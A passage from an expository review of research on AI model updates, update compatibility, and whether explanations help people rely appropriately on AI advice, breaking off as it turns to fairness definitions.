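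In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) focus on the user rather than the model. They describe update opacity as a failure of epistemic accessibility over time, meaning that users don't get usable information about changes relevant to relying on a system. Users need to understand an update well enough to identify the reason for the new output and act on it, but they don't need a complete causal account. They can lack this understanding because nobody recorded the change, which better logging would solve. Better logging wouldn't help if the record is in a technical file that a doctor can't consult during an emergency, or if the doctor reads it and can't understand it.

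Ferrario and Hatherley also count changes outside the model. Suppose the lender from the earlier examples keeps its original weights of 0.6 and 0.4 but raises its approval threshold from 5 to 5.2. An applicant with income 5.5 and account age 4.5 scores 5.1 before and after the change, with the same SHAP contributions. The lender would have approved this applicant under the old threshold but now refuses, and the SHAP contributions don't show the loan officer why.

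### Counting the answers an update breaks

Bansal and colleagues measure how far an update preserves what users have learned. They define compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

C(h₁, h₂) = Σ A(x, h₁(x)) · A(x, h₂(x)) / Σ A(x, h₁(x))

Here h₁ is the old version, h₂ is the new one, and A is 1 if a version answers case x correctly and 0 if it does not. Both sums run over all cases.

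Suppose the old version of a model is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new version is right on 85, including only 70 of the original 80. Compatibility, the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right, is 70/80, or 0.875. The update corrects 15 old errors and introduces 10 new ones. Those 10 are two thirds of the new version's 15 errors, and they occur in cases where an experienced user has learned to trust the model.

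A compatibility of 0.875 is in the lower half of the possible range, though it may sound high. The old version was wrong on only 20 cases, so it must have been right on at least 65 of the 85 cases that the new version gets right. The lowest possible compatibility is therefore 65/80, or about 0.81, and the highest is 1.

### A more accurate assistant that lowers earnings

Bansal and colleagues studied how such updates affect people by building a game in which crowd workers decide whether boxes are defective. An AI assistant recommends an answer for each box. The player can accept it, earning 4 cents if it is right and losing 16 cents if it is wrong, or choose "compute", which always gives the right answer but earns nothing. The researchers assigned the labels at random so that players could not learn to recognise a defective box, only which kinds of box the assistant got wrong, for example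 every blue square.

The assistant began with 80% accuracy, at which accepting every recommendation earns nothing on average, because the expected gain (0.8 × 4 cents) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 16 cents). After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised accuracy to 85%. For one group, the assistant still failed on the same kind of box. For another, the update was compatible, meaning it introduced no new errors, so an assistant that had failed on all blue squares might now fail only on small blue squares. For the remaining group, the update was incompatible, and the assistant began to fail on boxes it had previously got right.

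Players with the incompatible update did worse than they would have with no update, even though their assistant had become more accurate. The compatible update improved performance. Earnings dropped after the incompatible update, then stabilised as players learned the new pattern of errors.

The drop can be so large because of the rewards. The table shows the rewards in the example of 100 cases for a player who has learned exactly when the old version fails and chooses "compute" in those cases.

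| | Old version | Update with 10 new errors | Update with no new errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| Compatibility | – | 0.875 | 1 |
| Earnings if the player keeps the old habits | $3.20 | $1.20 | $3.20 |
| Earnings once the player has relearned | – | $3.40 | $3.40 |

A player who relearns perfectly gains 20 cents per 100 boxes, while one who carries on as before loses $2. The loss is this large because Bansal and colleagues imitated high-stakes work by making mistakes expensive.

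Doctors might do better or worse than these players. They can use their medical knowledge to spot some wrong answers without having seen the model make that mistake before, which the game ruled out by design. But the players learned the result of every decision immediately. A doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out, so relearning would probably take much longer. Hatherley expects update opacity to lengthen relearning further, because users who don't know what changed have to discover it from the model's mistakes.

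### Training a model not to make new errors

Ordinary retraining doesn't take the old version's answers into account. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples, retrained them on 5,000 and averaged the results of 500 runs. The table shows AUROC, the ranking measure used earlier for the intensive-care models, before and after retraining, along with compatibility.

| | Logistic regression: AUROC | Logistic regression: compatibility | Neural network: AUROC | Neural network: compatibility |
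|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | 0.72 to 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | 0.68 to 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.71 to 0.84 | 0.76 |

The lowest figure, 0.40, means that the new model got 60% of the old model's right answers wrong. The new model may therefore have given fewer right answers overall, despite ranking patients better. If the old model was right on 70% of patients, the new one could be right on at most 58%, even if it corrected every old error. The new model must have been less accurate if the old one was right on more than about 63% of patients. Few routine updates multiply the training data by 25, so compatibility in practice is probably higher than in this table.

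Developers can raise compatibility by adding a penalty for new errors to the loss:

L_c = L + λ_c · D, where D = 1(h₁(x) = y) · L(x, y, h₂)

L is the ordinary loss, which grows as the new version gives less probability to the correct answer y. The term 1(h₁(x) = y) is 1 if the old version got the case right and 0 if it didn't. The penalty D, which Bansal and colleagues call dissonance, therefore equals the ordinary loss for cases the old version got right and is 0 otherwise, and λ_c sets the penalty's strength. If the new version gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6, the ordinary loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. With λ_c = 1, the total loss is 1.02 if the old version got the case right and 0.51 if it didn't, so training puts twice as much weight on keeping old successes as on correcting old mistakes.

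The researchers also tried penalising any departure from the old version's probabilities. This did worse than penalising only new errors on all three datasets, partly because it encourages the new version to copy the old one's mistakes. With the new-error penalty, developers could gain some compatibility while losing little predictive performance, but high compatibility meant losing much more.

The penalty also requires someone to know the right answers. Hatherley gives the example of sepsis, for which doctors have no agreed definition or diagnostic test. If a model learns from its users, its labels may also contain mistakes that users picked up from the old version's explanations. If an estate agent has come to overvalue balconies because the old model did, the penalty would count that shared mistake as correct and discourage the new model from fixing it.

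A single compatibility score also ignores differences between users. A new error does little harm to someone who never trusted the model on that kind of case. Bansal and colleagues therefore define a local version of compatibility, which counts only cases where a particular user trusts the model and the old version was right. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) observe that an update can improve a system overall and still hurt individual users, so they tailor the balance between compatibility and accuracy to each person. This seems sensible for a personal email sorter, but in a hospital it could give two doctors different advice about the same patient.

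### The same answers for different reasons

Compatibility is measured only on a model's answers, so an update can score a perfect 1 and still change the explanation for every answer. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) studied how people react to such updates. Crowd workers judged 30 cases with a model's help. In one experiment, they decided whether mushrooms were poisonous, which most people know little about. In two others, they predicted whether borrowers would default on loans, a task where everyday knowledge can help. For each case, participants made their own prediction, saw the model's prediction and the two features that SHAP ranked as contributing most to it, and then gave a final answer. They never found out whether they or the model had been right.

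In one experiment, all participants used the same model for the first 15 of 30 cases. The researchers then announced an update and gave each of three groups a different new version for the remaining 15. The new versions made identical predictions and differed only in their explanations, so the design isolates the effect of the explanations well. One version cited the same two features the old model would have cited, another usually kept one of them, and the third almost always replaced both.

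For the loan experiments, Wang and Yin first asked 184 other people which features they considered relevant. In one experiment, the old model's explanations used features that people thought irrelevant, such as the applicant's state and the month of the loan, and the most changed version replaced them with relevant ones, such as income and credit score. The other experiment reversed this change. The table shows the differences, in standard deviations, between the group whose explanations changed most and the group whose explanations stayed the same.

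| | Mushrooms | Loans, reasons become sensible | Loans, reasons become odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid participants | 361 | 394 | 412 |
| Adoption of the model's advice | no reliable change | no reliable change | no reliable change |
| Reported trust | no reliable change | +0.27 | −0.20 |
| Reported satisfaction | no reliable change | +0.38 | −0.39 |
| Reported trust, people who understood the old model | no reliable change | +0.52 | −0.52 |

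The changes in trust among all loan participants are slightly uncertain, since both confidence intervals just include zero. They are clearer among people who had correctly answered three questions about how the old model made its predictions. Only 27% to 29% of participants did so, even though Wang and Yin had chosen the first 15 cases to repeat three simple patterns. Most users of a real model, with far more patterns to learn, may not understand the reasons for its predictions well enough to notice when an update changes them.

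Participants' reported trust followed their prior beliefs about lending, but their decisions didn't. When the model stopped citing credit scores and started citing the month of the loan, they said they trusted it less but followed its advice about as often as before. Such a change is a good reason to check a model's advice more carefully, but these participants may have been right to keep following it, because its predictions were the same as the other groups'. The experiment can't show how people would behave if odd new reasons came with worse predictions, which is the more dangerous case.

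Wang and Yin argue that subtler changes in explanation are even less likely to affect behaviour, since the changes they tested were deliberately obvious. That seems reasonable for laypeople with only a small bonus at stake, but they caution against applying this conclusion to experts or life-and-death decisions.

Wang and Yin's most surprising finding was that, in all three experiments, the more people felt the explanations had changed, the more accurate they believed the new version to be. When the reasons became odd, the conflict with people's own knowledge lowered their estimates of accuracy, but when the reasons became sensible, the better fit did not clearly raise them. Wang and Yin suspect that people expect every update to be an improvement and take a large change in the explanation as a sign of a large improvement.

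This evidence is weaker than the comparison between groups. It comes from a statistical model of the 98 to 120 people in each experiment who had understood the old version, and relates two answers from the same questionnaire. Someone who tends to agree with statements would report both a big change and a big improvement.

### Expecting updates to be improvements

Other experiments also suggest people expect updates to help. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) had 300 people judge a simulated AI's identifications of shapes or animals, some familiar, such as a circle or a cat, and others invented or obscure. The AI was accurate at first, then made many errors, then became accurate again. Before it recovered, participants saw an apology, a denial, a promise to do better, an announcement that the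 model had changed, or no message.

The AI was equally accurate after every message. Trust recovered only partly when people saw no message, but rose above its original level when they were told of an update. Some recovery was justified because the AI had improved. But it had also been accurate at the start, so the extra trust seems to come from the announcement. Participants couldn't check the AI's answers about unfamiliar things, and judged those answers by how well it did on familiar ones. An update that improved a model on easy cases and made it worse on hard ones would be especially likely to mislead them.

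People may even see improvement where nothing has changed, as they did in the text experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues.

Without an announcement, people may not notice an update. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) asked online participants to search for matching faces in historical photographs eight times, switching at random between a face-recognition model from 2017 and one from 2021. They also ran a two-week diary study with ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a site for identifying old portraits, who could choose between the two models. Users struggled to notice when the model changed, though the change affected their behaviour and performance, and they developed conflicting theories about how the models differed. The system listed similar faces without explaining the results. Wang and Yin's participants did notice when explanations changed, but they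 knew the model had been updated.

In the most useful of these later experiments, reported in *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 participants judged updates made from their own feedback. They watched a software agent move around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava, and corrected its moves. The software then chose the ready-made policy (a rule for choosing moves) that best matched their corrections. Each participant went through five rounds. The researchers warned everyone that an update could make the agent worse.

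One group received only a notice of each update, which took effect automatically. The other groups watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. They saw the board on which they had given feedback, a random board, or the board on which the two policies' scores differed most.

The warning was justified. In the group with automatic updates, the new policy did better on the feedback board in 74% of cases, but its average performance across 18 boards improved in only 65%. When an update did not improve that average, people who had watched the feedback board chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance, compared with 72.7% for people who had watched the board with the largest difference.

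When updates helped, people who watched the feedback board correctly judged the effect on that same board 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for those who watched the board with the largest difference. They also gave it higher ratings for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. But it was a poor guide to the agent's behaviour elsewhere. Similarly, a user who marks a photograph's background as irrelevant and then looks at the same photograph again would learn little about how the model treats other photographs.

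On a seven-point scale, overall satisfaction with the demonstrations was similar across the groups, at 4.98 for the feedback board, 4.90 for the largest difference and 4.61 for a random board. A company that chose its update notices by user satisfaction could easily pick one that hides bad updates.

### Remedies and their costs

Compatible updates require the least adjustment from users, who can carry on as before. They suit small, frequent revisions where a little lost accuracy doesn't matter much. They work less well for drift, because a large change in the data may require large changes in the model.

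Developers can also tell users what has changed. Hatherley proposes update cards, which would list new accuracy figures, changes in the training data and new weaknesses. A card could warn the doctor in Bansal's example about elderly patients, but it wouldn't explain why a particular patient received a different diagnosis. Hatherley also doubts that developers could keep cards current for a system that changes every other day. Few programmers would read a card for each of Composer's updates, which can come several times a day. Ferrario and Hatherley would disclose only changes large enough to affect how people should use the system, and deciding which changes qualify is partly a legal question.

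For individual cases, Hatherley suggests bi-factual explanations, which compare two things that really happened. From such an explanation, a doctor could learn why the current version diagnosed heart failure in this patient when the old one diagnosed pneumonia in a similar patient. Developers have ways to compute differences between versions, but the results may only approximate what changed, and a plausible approximation could make the doctor overconfident. The explanation also gives a busy doctor more to read.

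Wang and Yin recommend highlighting the parts of an explanation that have changed and saying why they changed. They didn't test this, and their results are a reason for caution. If people take a large change in explanation as a sign of higher accuracy, highlighting the change could make a worse model look better. Solomon's demonstrations avoided this problem because participants knew the scoring rules and could see which policy did better. Highlighting probably helps most when users can see the consequences of a change as well as its size. Solomon and colleagues could pick the most revealing board only because they could score both policies on it. This is harder outside a game because the right answer may not be known yet.

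For high-stakes work, Hatherley prefers a model simple enough to read, at least until better remedies exist. He thinks this could eliminate update opacity, and that any loss of accuracy might be worth it if doctors and models then work better together. With a readable model, people can see why an answer changed, for example because the lender swapped its weights for income and account age. But they can't tell from the weights alone which set predicts repayment better. Similarly, the doctor with two matching patients would still need evidence about outcomes.

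Developers could also keep the old version running for a while and flag the cases where the two versions disagree. In the example with 100 cases, if each answer is yes or no, the versions disagree on 25, including all 10 new errors. They agree on the other 75 and are right on 70 of those (93%). A user could follow the model where the versions agree and think harder about the rest, without relearning its weaknesses from scratch. Developers would have to run two models, and the old one would become less useful as the data changed. None of these experiments tested such a flag, and people who assume that newer is better might ignore it.

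## Whether explanations improve reliance on AI advice

If an explanation doesn't help people tell good advice from bad while a model stays the same, it is unlikely to help them when the model changes. Researchers have tested explanations with fixed models many times. In a typical experiment, people make a series of decisions with a model's advice, some of them also see reasons for the advice, and the researchers compare the groups' results.

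### Measuring appropriate reliance

Suppose a loan officer decides on each application before seeing a model's advice, and the two disagree on 100 applications. The officer should switch on the 60 where the model is right and keep the original decision on the other 40, where the officer is right.

The switching rate is the share of wrong first answers that a person changes after receiving correct advice. The keeping rate is the share of correct first answers that a person keeps despite wrong advice. Appropriate reliance means both rates are high. A low switching rate is underreliance, and a low keeping rate is overreliance. The table shows how many applications the officer gets right in the end.

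| | Applications | Right without explanations | Right with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong, advice right | 60 | 30 | 42 |
| First answer right, advice wrong | 40 | 28 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 58 | 60 |

Explanations raise the switching rate from 50% to 70% but lower the keeping rate from 70% to 45%. The officer's correct decisions rise from 58 to 60, but the officer also follows wrong advice 22 times instead of 12. An officer who accepted all the advice would also have made 60 correct decisions.

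Such explanations help only if the model is right often enough, which at these rates means in more than about 56% of disagreements. If an update made the model worse, so that it was right in only 40 of 100 disagreements, the officer would get 62 right without explanations (0.5 × 40 + 0.7 × 60) and 55 right with them (0.7 × 40 + 0.45 × 60).

Researchers can calculate the switching and keeping rates only if people answer once before they see the advice. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance from people's decisions, and 20 of them used this procedure. If people see the advice immediately, researchers can count how often their answers follow correct advice and how often they depart from wrong advice. Those counts include people who would have given the same answer without the advice, so they aren't comparable with the switching and keeping rates.

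The 22 studies tested many ways of improving appropriate reliance, including explanations. Seven reported an improvement, five a deterioration and six no clear effect. This tally doesn't account for the size of each study or of its effect, so it can't show the average effect.

### What the pooled experiments compare

A meta-analysis combines many experiments into one estimate, usually expressed in standard deviations of participants' scores. The result depends heavily on what the researchers compare. Alufaisan and Marusich (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared people who decided alone, with a model's prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation. Predictions tended to make decisions more accurate, but the study found no conclusive evidence that explanations improved accuracy further.

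Two meta-analyses have since made the same comparisons on a larger scale: Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, and Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. Both cover classification tasks and exclude experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations.

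| | Comparison | Evidence | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | Explained advice against no help | 5,083 participants | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) |
| Schemmer and colleagues | Explained against unexplained advice | 999 observations | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag | Explained advice against no help | 4,589 participants | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Haag | Explained against unexplained advice | 7,706 participants | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

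The large differences come from comparing people who had both advice and explanations with people who had neither, so they mostly reflect the value of the advice. Only the comparison with unexplained advice isolates the effect of the explanation, and that effect is tiny. In a recent experiment on used-car prices, participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points. If that is typical, the gain of 0.09 standard deviations from adding explanations to advice is about one percentage point, and the gain of 0.52 from providing both is about six.

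Even that one point may be an overestimate. When Haag graded the studies for risk of bias, such as from poor randomisation, the effect was 0.28 in the weakest studies and 0.05 in the soundest, too small to distinguish from zero. The type of explanation (feature attribution, counterfactual or similar examples) made no significant difference. With five unusual results out of 68 removed, the rest varied little, so few experiments seem to have found that explanations raised accuracy a lot.

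Both meta-analyses pool the share of correct decisions, so their results could still miss changes in how people rely on advice. In the loan officer's case, that share barely moved while overreliance nearly doubled.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone set a higher standard in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 74 studies that compared people working with AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average the combination did worse, and explanations didn't change that. The advice may still have helped people. If a person scores 65% alone, a model 75%, and the two together 70%, the person does better with the advice, but the combination does worse than the model.

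*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analyses these studies and argues that most gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the 74 included a condition that showed participants the correct answer after each case. In studies that offered explanations without this feedback, people working with the AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, though the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

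The idea is plausible because people who see outcomes can learn which of the model's reasons tend to accompany mistakes. But no study assigned feedback at random, so the ten that offered it may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as having easier tasks. The positive estimate is also too uncertain to rule out no benefit.

### Agreeing more often

The used-car experiment distinguishes better judgement from agreement with the AI. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, had judged each car from its photographs alone, its specifications alone, and both together. Half the participants saw only the combined verdict, and half saw all three. Within each half, some also read a short written reason for each verdict they saw.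 The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

| | No written reasons | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 61.8 | 63.9 |
| All three verdicts | 63.1 | 66.9 |

Written reasons added 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in the other. The improvement came from people following correct advice more often (74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%). Reasons did not make people better at overriding wrong advice, which they did 37.7% of the time with reasons and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

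The combined verdict was right for 75% of the cars, so anyone who accepted it every time would have beaten the best group by eight percentage points. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of cases, and about two thirds of those overrides replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. When a model is this much better than its users, almost anything that makes them agree with it will raise their accuracy.

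Showing all three verdicts had a clearer drawback. Participants followed correct advice more often (74.7% of the time, up from 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%). They followed the combined verdict more when they could see that the verdicts from the photographs and the specifications agreed. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the other two agreed. In ordinary use, agreement between two sources may well be a sign that the advice is right, so participants had some reason to treat it as one. But seeing the two disagree, which might have prompted a closer look, made no difference to their decisions.

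Supporting details in chatbot answers have a similar effect. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers from a fictional language model. Some answers were right and some wrong, and some came with supporting details, clickable sources or both. The details made people rely more on right and wrong answers alike. Unlike a feature attribution, these details are arguments that the answer is true and needn't describe how the model arrived at it. If they are fluent, they can evidently persuade people even when the answer is wrong.

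### Trust and satisfaction as separate outcomes

Explanations look more successful when researchers measure trust. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it. This correlation alone doesn't show whether the trust was deserved or whether people's decisions improved.

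Trust may discourage people from checking AI advice. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted the AI system more were more likely to follow its recommendations. They also used its explanations more often (a correlation of 0.26) and looked less often at the underlying evidence (−0.29), which could have shown that the system was wrong. Trust accounted for only 7% to 8% of the variation in how often people used either one.

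User satisfaction is also a poor measure of whether explanations help. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practise choosing at what age someone should start claiming a US Social Security pension. After each choice, everyone saw the best answer. One group also read a real explanation, another read an empty one that only restated known facts, and the third read neither. On a later test without help, the group given real explanations earned larger bonuses than either of the others, while the empty explanations brought no benefit. Yet participants found both kinds equally satisfying. The experiment measured learning rather than reliance, but a company that judged its explanations by user ratings could misjudge their effect on either.

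Reported trust is more useful for predicting what someone will do next. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), laypeople answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses, with 30 problems per participant. For each problem, participants answered, saw a simulated assistant's advice and its stated confidence, answered again, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

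Srinivasan and Thomason then used these ratings to decide when to explain. If trust was 4 or lower, the assistant gave reasons for its advice. At those times, underreliance fell by 13–31% and decisions became 10–19% more accurate, depending on the task. Giving reasons every time worked less well and made the doctors' decisions less accurate. If trust was above 8, the assistant gave counter-explanations, which list reasons why the advice might be wrong. These reduced overreliance by 10–23%.

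These effects are larger than expected from the meta-analyses, but the groups were small, with 30 laypeople or 20 doctors in each. The method also requires asking people after every decision how much they trust the assistant, which would soon annoy a working doctor. The researchers tried to estimate trust from users' behaviour instead, but their estimates weren't accurate enough.

A more basic objection is that a system that presents arguments for its advice whenever users become sceptical could lead them to dismiss justified doubts, for example after an update has made it worse. The results partly answer this, because the biggest gains came with an assistant that overstated its confidence and was right only 64% of the time. But that assistant was equally unreliable throughout, and participants learned the right answer after every problem. Users whose trust has just fallen because the model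 got worse are in a different situation, and may need a warning more than an argument for the model's advice.

### Making advice cheaper to check

Explanations achieve so little partly because many people barely read them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed the decisions of 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants gave a first answer, saw a system's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and answered again. In 44.8% of cases they spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

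The researchers also hid an instruction inside one explanation, telling people to choose the option that contradicted both the data and the advice. Of those who were shown it, 87% didn't follow it. This figure overstates the problem somewhat, because every participant's first answer on that case already matched the advice, so they had little reason to read on. In general, people spent about 46% less time on their second answer when the advice matched their first.

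Skimming may be a sensible use of time. *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) summarises a cost-benefit account that Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed in 2023, in which explanations reduce overreliance when they lower the cost of verifying the advice. Suppose a correct answer earns 10 cents and the advice is wrong 20% of the time. Catching every error would be worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 cents per case. If a person values their time at 6 cents a minute and needs a minute to solve the problem alone, checking that way costs 6 cents, so accepting the advice is the better choice. An explanation that lets them check the advice in ten seconds reduces the cost to 1 cent, which makes checking worthwhile.

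On this account, explanations should help most where an answer is harder to find than to check. A finished sudoku, for example, takes far less time to check than to solve. By contrast, a loan officer can read that income contributed +0.6 to an applicant's score and be no closer to knowing whether the applicant will repay. Many of the tasks in explainability experiments, such as predicting reoffending or student drop-out, are more like the loan decision than the sudoku.

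Worked mathematics is closer to the sudoku. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had 125 students check ten solutions to school arithmetic problems and find any wrong step. One group read the reasoning in ordinary paragraphs. Three others saw the same reasoning in interactive form: highlighted steps shown one at a time, lines of simple code, or a diagram with quantities as nodes and operations as links. The interactive displays also gave each quantity the same colour throughout.

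For example, a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long measures 60 inches (5 feet) by 120 inches (10 feet), so its area is 50 square feet. If a solution gives 60 inches as 6 feet, the final answer becomes 60 square feet. Readers of ordinary paragraphs have to find that error among several sentences, while readers of the diagram can check each link separately.

| | Judged the solution correctly | Located the wrong step | Seconds per solution |
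|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Lines of code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The results for locating errors are the most reliable here because nine of the ten solutions contained a mistake. A student who marked every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90% in the first column, better than any group, but could not have located the wrong step that way. The differences in time were not statistically significant, so the displays seem to have made checking more effective without necessarily making it quicker.

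This experiment shows that a good display can help people check better when checking is their whole job, but not that they will choose to check. The students knew they were looking for mistakes and found them in almost every solution, whereas someone using a good model might see 20 correct solutions in a row and stop looking. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment also provides little evidence about false alarms.

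Readers can also check figures from data analysis if the software shows where they came from. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that attaches the calculation steps to each figure it reports. In the paper's example, a chatbot tells a shop's manager that 31.3% of users leave between filling a cart and starting to pay. When the manager points at the figure, the chatbot shows that 67.3% of South African mobile visitors put something in their cart, 36% reached the checkout, and 31.3% is the difference. A careful reader can then see that the claim is easy to misread, because 31.3% is a share of all these visitors. Of those who had filled a cart, 31.3/67.3, or nearly 47%, left before reaching the checkout.

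In one experiment with 90 people, where every claim was correct, participants rated claims with these citations as more accurate than claims with no explanation. In another experiment with 90 people, where some claims contained errors, participants rated the wrong claims as less accurate with citations than with program code or no explanation. Appropriate reliance requires both effects, but they come from separate experiments with different tasks, and Law and colleagues measured accuracy ratings, not decisions.

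In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, clickable sources made people rely more on Theta's correct answers and less on its wrong ones, although supporting details increased reliance on correct answers more. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied on those answers less than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or none. These contradictions arose naturally and weren't assigned at random, so the three questions may have differed in other ways. But the finding fits the cost-benefit account, because a reader can spot a contradiction without knowing anything about the subject.

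### Making people think first

Designers can also use cognitive forcing, which makes it harder to accept advice without thinking by adding a step that interrupts a quick decision. For example, users may have to give their own answer before they see the advice. In a 2021 experiment described by Spillner and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues compared three such designs with ordinary explanations. The forcing designs reduced overreliance more, but participants liked them less.

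Even a short wait can help if it comes after the advice. Srinivasan and Thomason made some participants wait ten seconds after seeing the advice whenever their trust was above 8, which reduced overreliance and improved accuracy on science questions. When trust was low, they showed a ten-second message before the advice saying that the AI was thinking. This didn't help, probably because participants had no new advice to consider during the wait. The message was also untrue, since the assistant did no extra reasoning, and users would be right to trust a real product somewhat less for using it.

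Forcing people to think doesn't guarantee that they will study the explanation. All participants in the drop-out experiment gave a first answer before they saw any advice, and most of those tested still missed the hidden instruction. Forcing people to think also takes time. A ten-second pause on each of 200 decisions a day adds up to 33 minutes, and giving a first answer takes longer than ten seconds if the case is hard.

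If the model learns from its users, the answer a user gives before seeing the AI's advice can also serve as a training label that isn't anchored to that advice, provided the developers store it along with the user's final answer.

### Wrong reasons for right advice

Most experiments on overreliance concern wrong advice, but incorrect explanations can do harm even when the advice is right. Spitzer and colleagues asked 160 people to classify buildings by architectural style without help, with AI advice alone, with advice and correct explanations, or with advice and incorrect explanations. People who saw incorrect explanations for correct advice did worse both while they had the AI's help and when they later classified buildings on their own. They also gave poorer accounts of how to tell the styles apart.

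The model's accuracy figures would not reveal this problem, because its advice is correct. In a system that retrains on users' answers, these false lessons could also end up in the training labels, like the estate agent's overvaluation of balconies.

An update could create such explanations by accident if the software keeps showing reasons computed for the old version. Those reasons may no longer describe why the new version gives its advice, which would make them unfaithful, though not necessarily false about the world. Spitzer and colleagues studied explanations that were wrong about architecture, so their result applies most directly when the old reasons were bad and the update was meant to remove them.

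### From fixed models to changing ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who briefly used a model that never changed. In the studies that Berger and colleagues re-analysed, participants typically attended one session, had no practice and judged a median of 30 cases. Only three of the ten studies with feedback looked at how people's use of the AI changed from case to case. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. A doctor who has used a model for a year knows more about its mistakes but also has more habits to unlearn.

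Explanations probably also make people more likely to agree with models that learn from their users, and this is riskier when a model's accuracy can fall. In the used-car experiment, written reasons made people follow correct advice 4.7 percentage points more often and override wrong advice 2.3 points less often. If these effects stayed the same as accuracy changed, written reasons would help overall as long as the advice was right at least 33% of the time. Showing all three verdicts raised the first rate by 4.9 points and lowered the second by 6.1, so it would do harm overall once accuracy fell below about 55%. These thresholds are rough, especially the first, because the 2.3-point fall could be due to chance. But an updated model that is better overall can easily be right less than 55% of the time on one type of case.

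What people learn from feedback is less likely to remain valid after an update. Berger and colleagues may be right that explanations work better when users see outcomes, but those users learn which reasons accompany the mistakes of a particular version. Players in Bansal's box-sorting game saw the result of every decision and still lost money when an update changed which cases the model got wrong. That game offered no explanations, and Wang and Yin's experiments varied the explanations across groups but kept the predictions the same. It is still unknown how the switching and keeping rates change when an update alters both the predictions and the explanations.

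Checking an answer directly should carry over best across model updates. A student who finds the wrong step in a solution, or a reader who opens a source and finds that it doesn't support the answer, doesn't need to know the model's record or which version produced the answer. But users still have to decide when to check. In the earlier example, if the advice is wrong 5% of the time, a perfect check is worth half a cent and costs 1 cent, so users would reasonably stop checking. If an update then raised the error rate to 20% for some kinds of case, checking those would be worth 2 cents, but users who had stopped checking would be slow to find out. With a notice giving the new error rate for each kind of case, they would know which ones to start checking again.

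## Whether explanations reveal unfair treatment

A model can be accurate enough for users to rely on and still treat one group of people worse than another. Many researchers expect explanations to expose such treatment so that people can correct it. Whether explanations do this depends partly on the definition of fairness, and the usual definitions conflict with one another.

### Three definitions of fairness

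Demographic parity requires a lender to approve the same share of applicants from every group. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, cite a rule from US anti-discrimination law under which an approval rate below 80% of the favoured group's is evidence of harm. Equal error rates require the lender to refuse the same share of good borrowers in each group and to approve the same share of people who will default. Individual fairness requires similar decisions for similar applicants.

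Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
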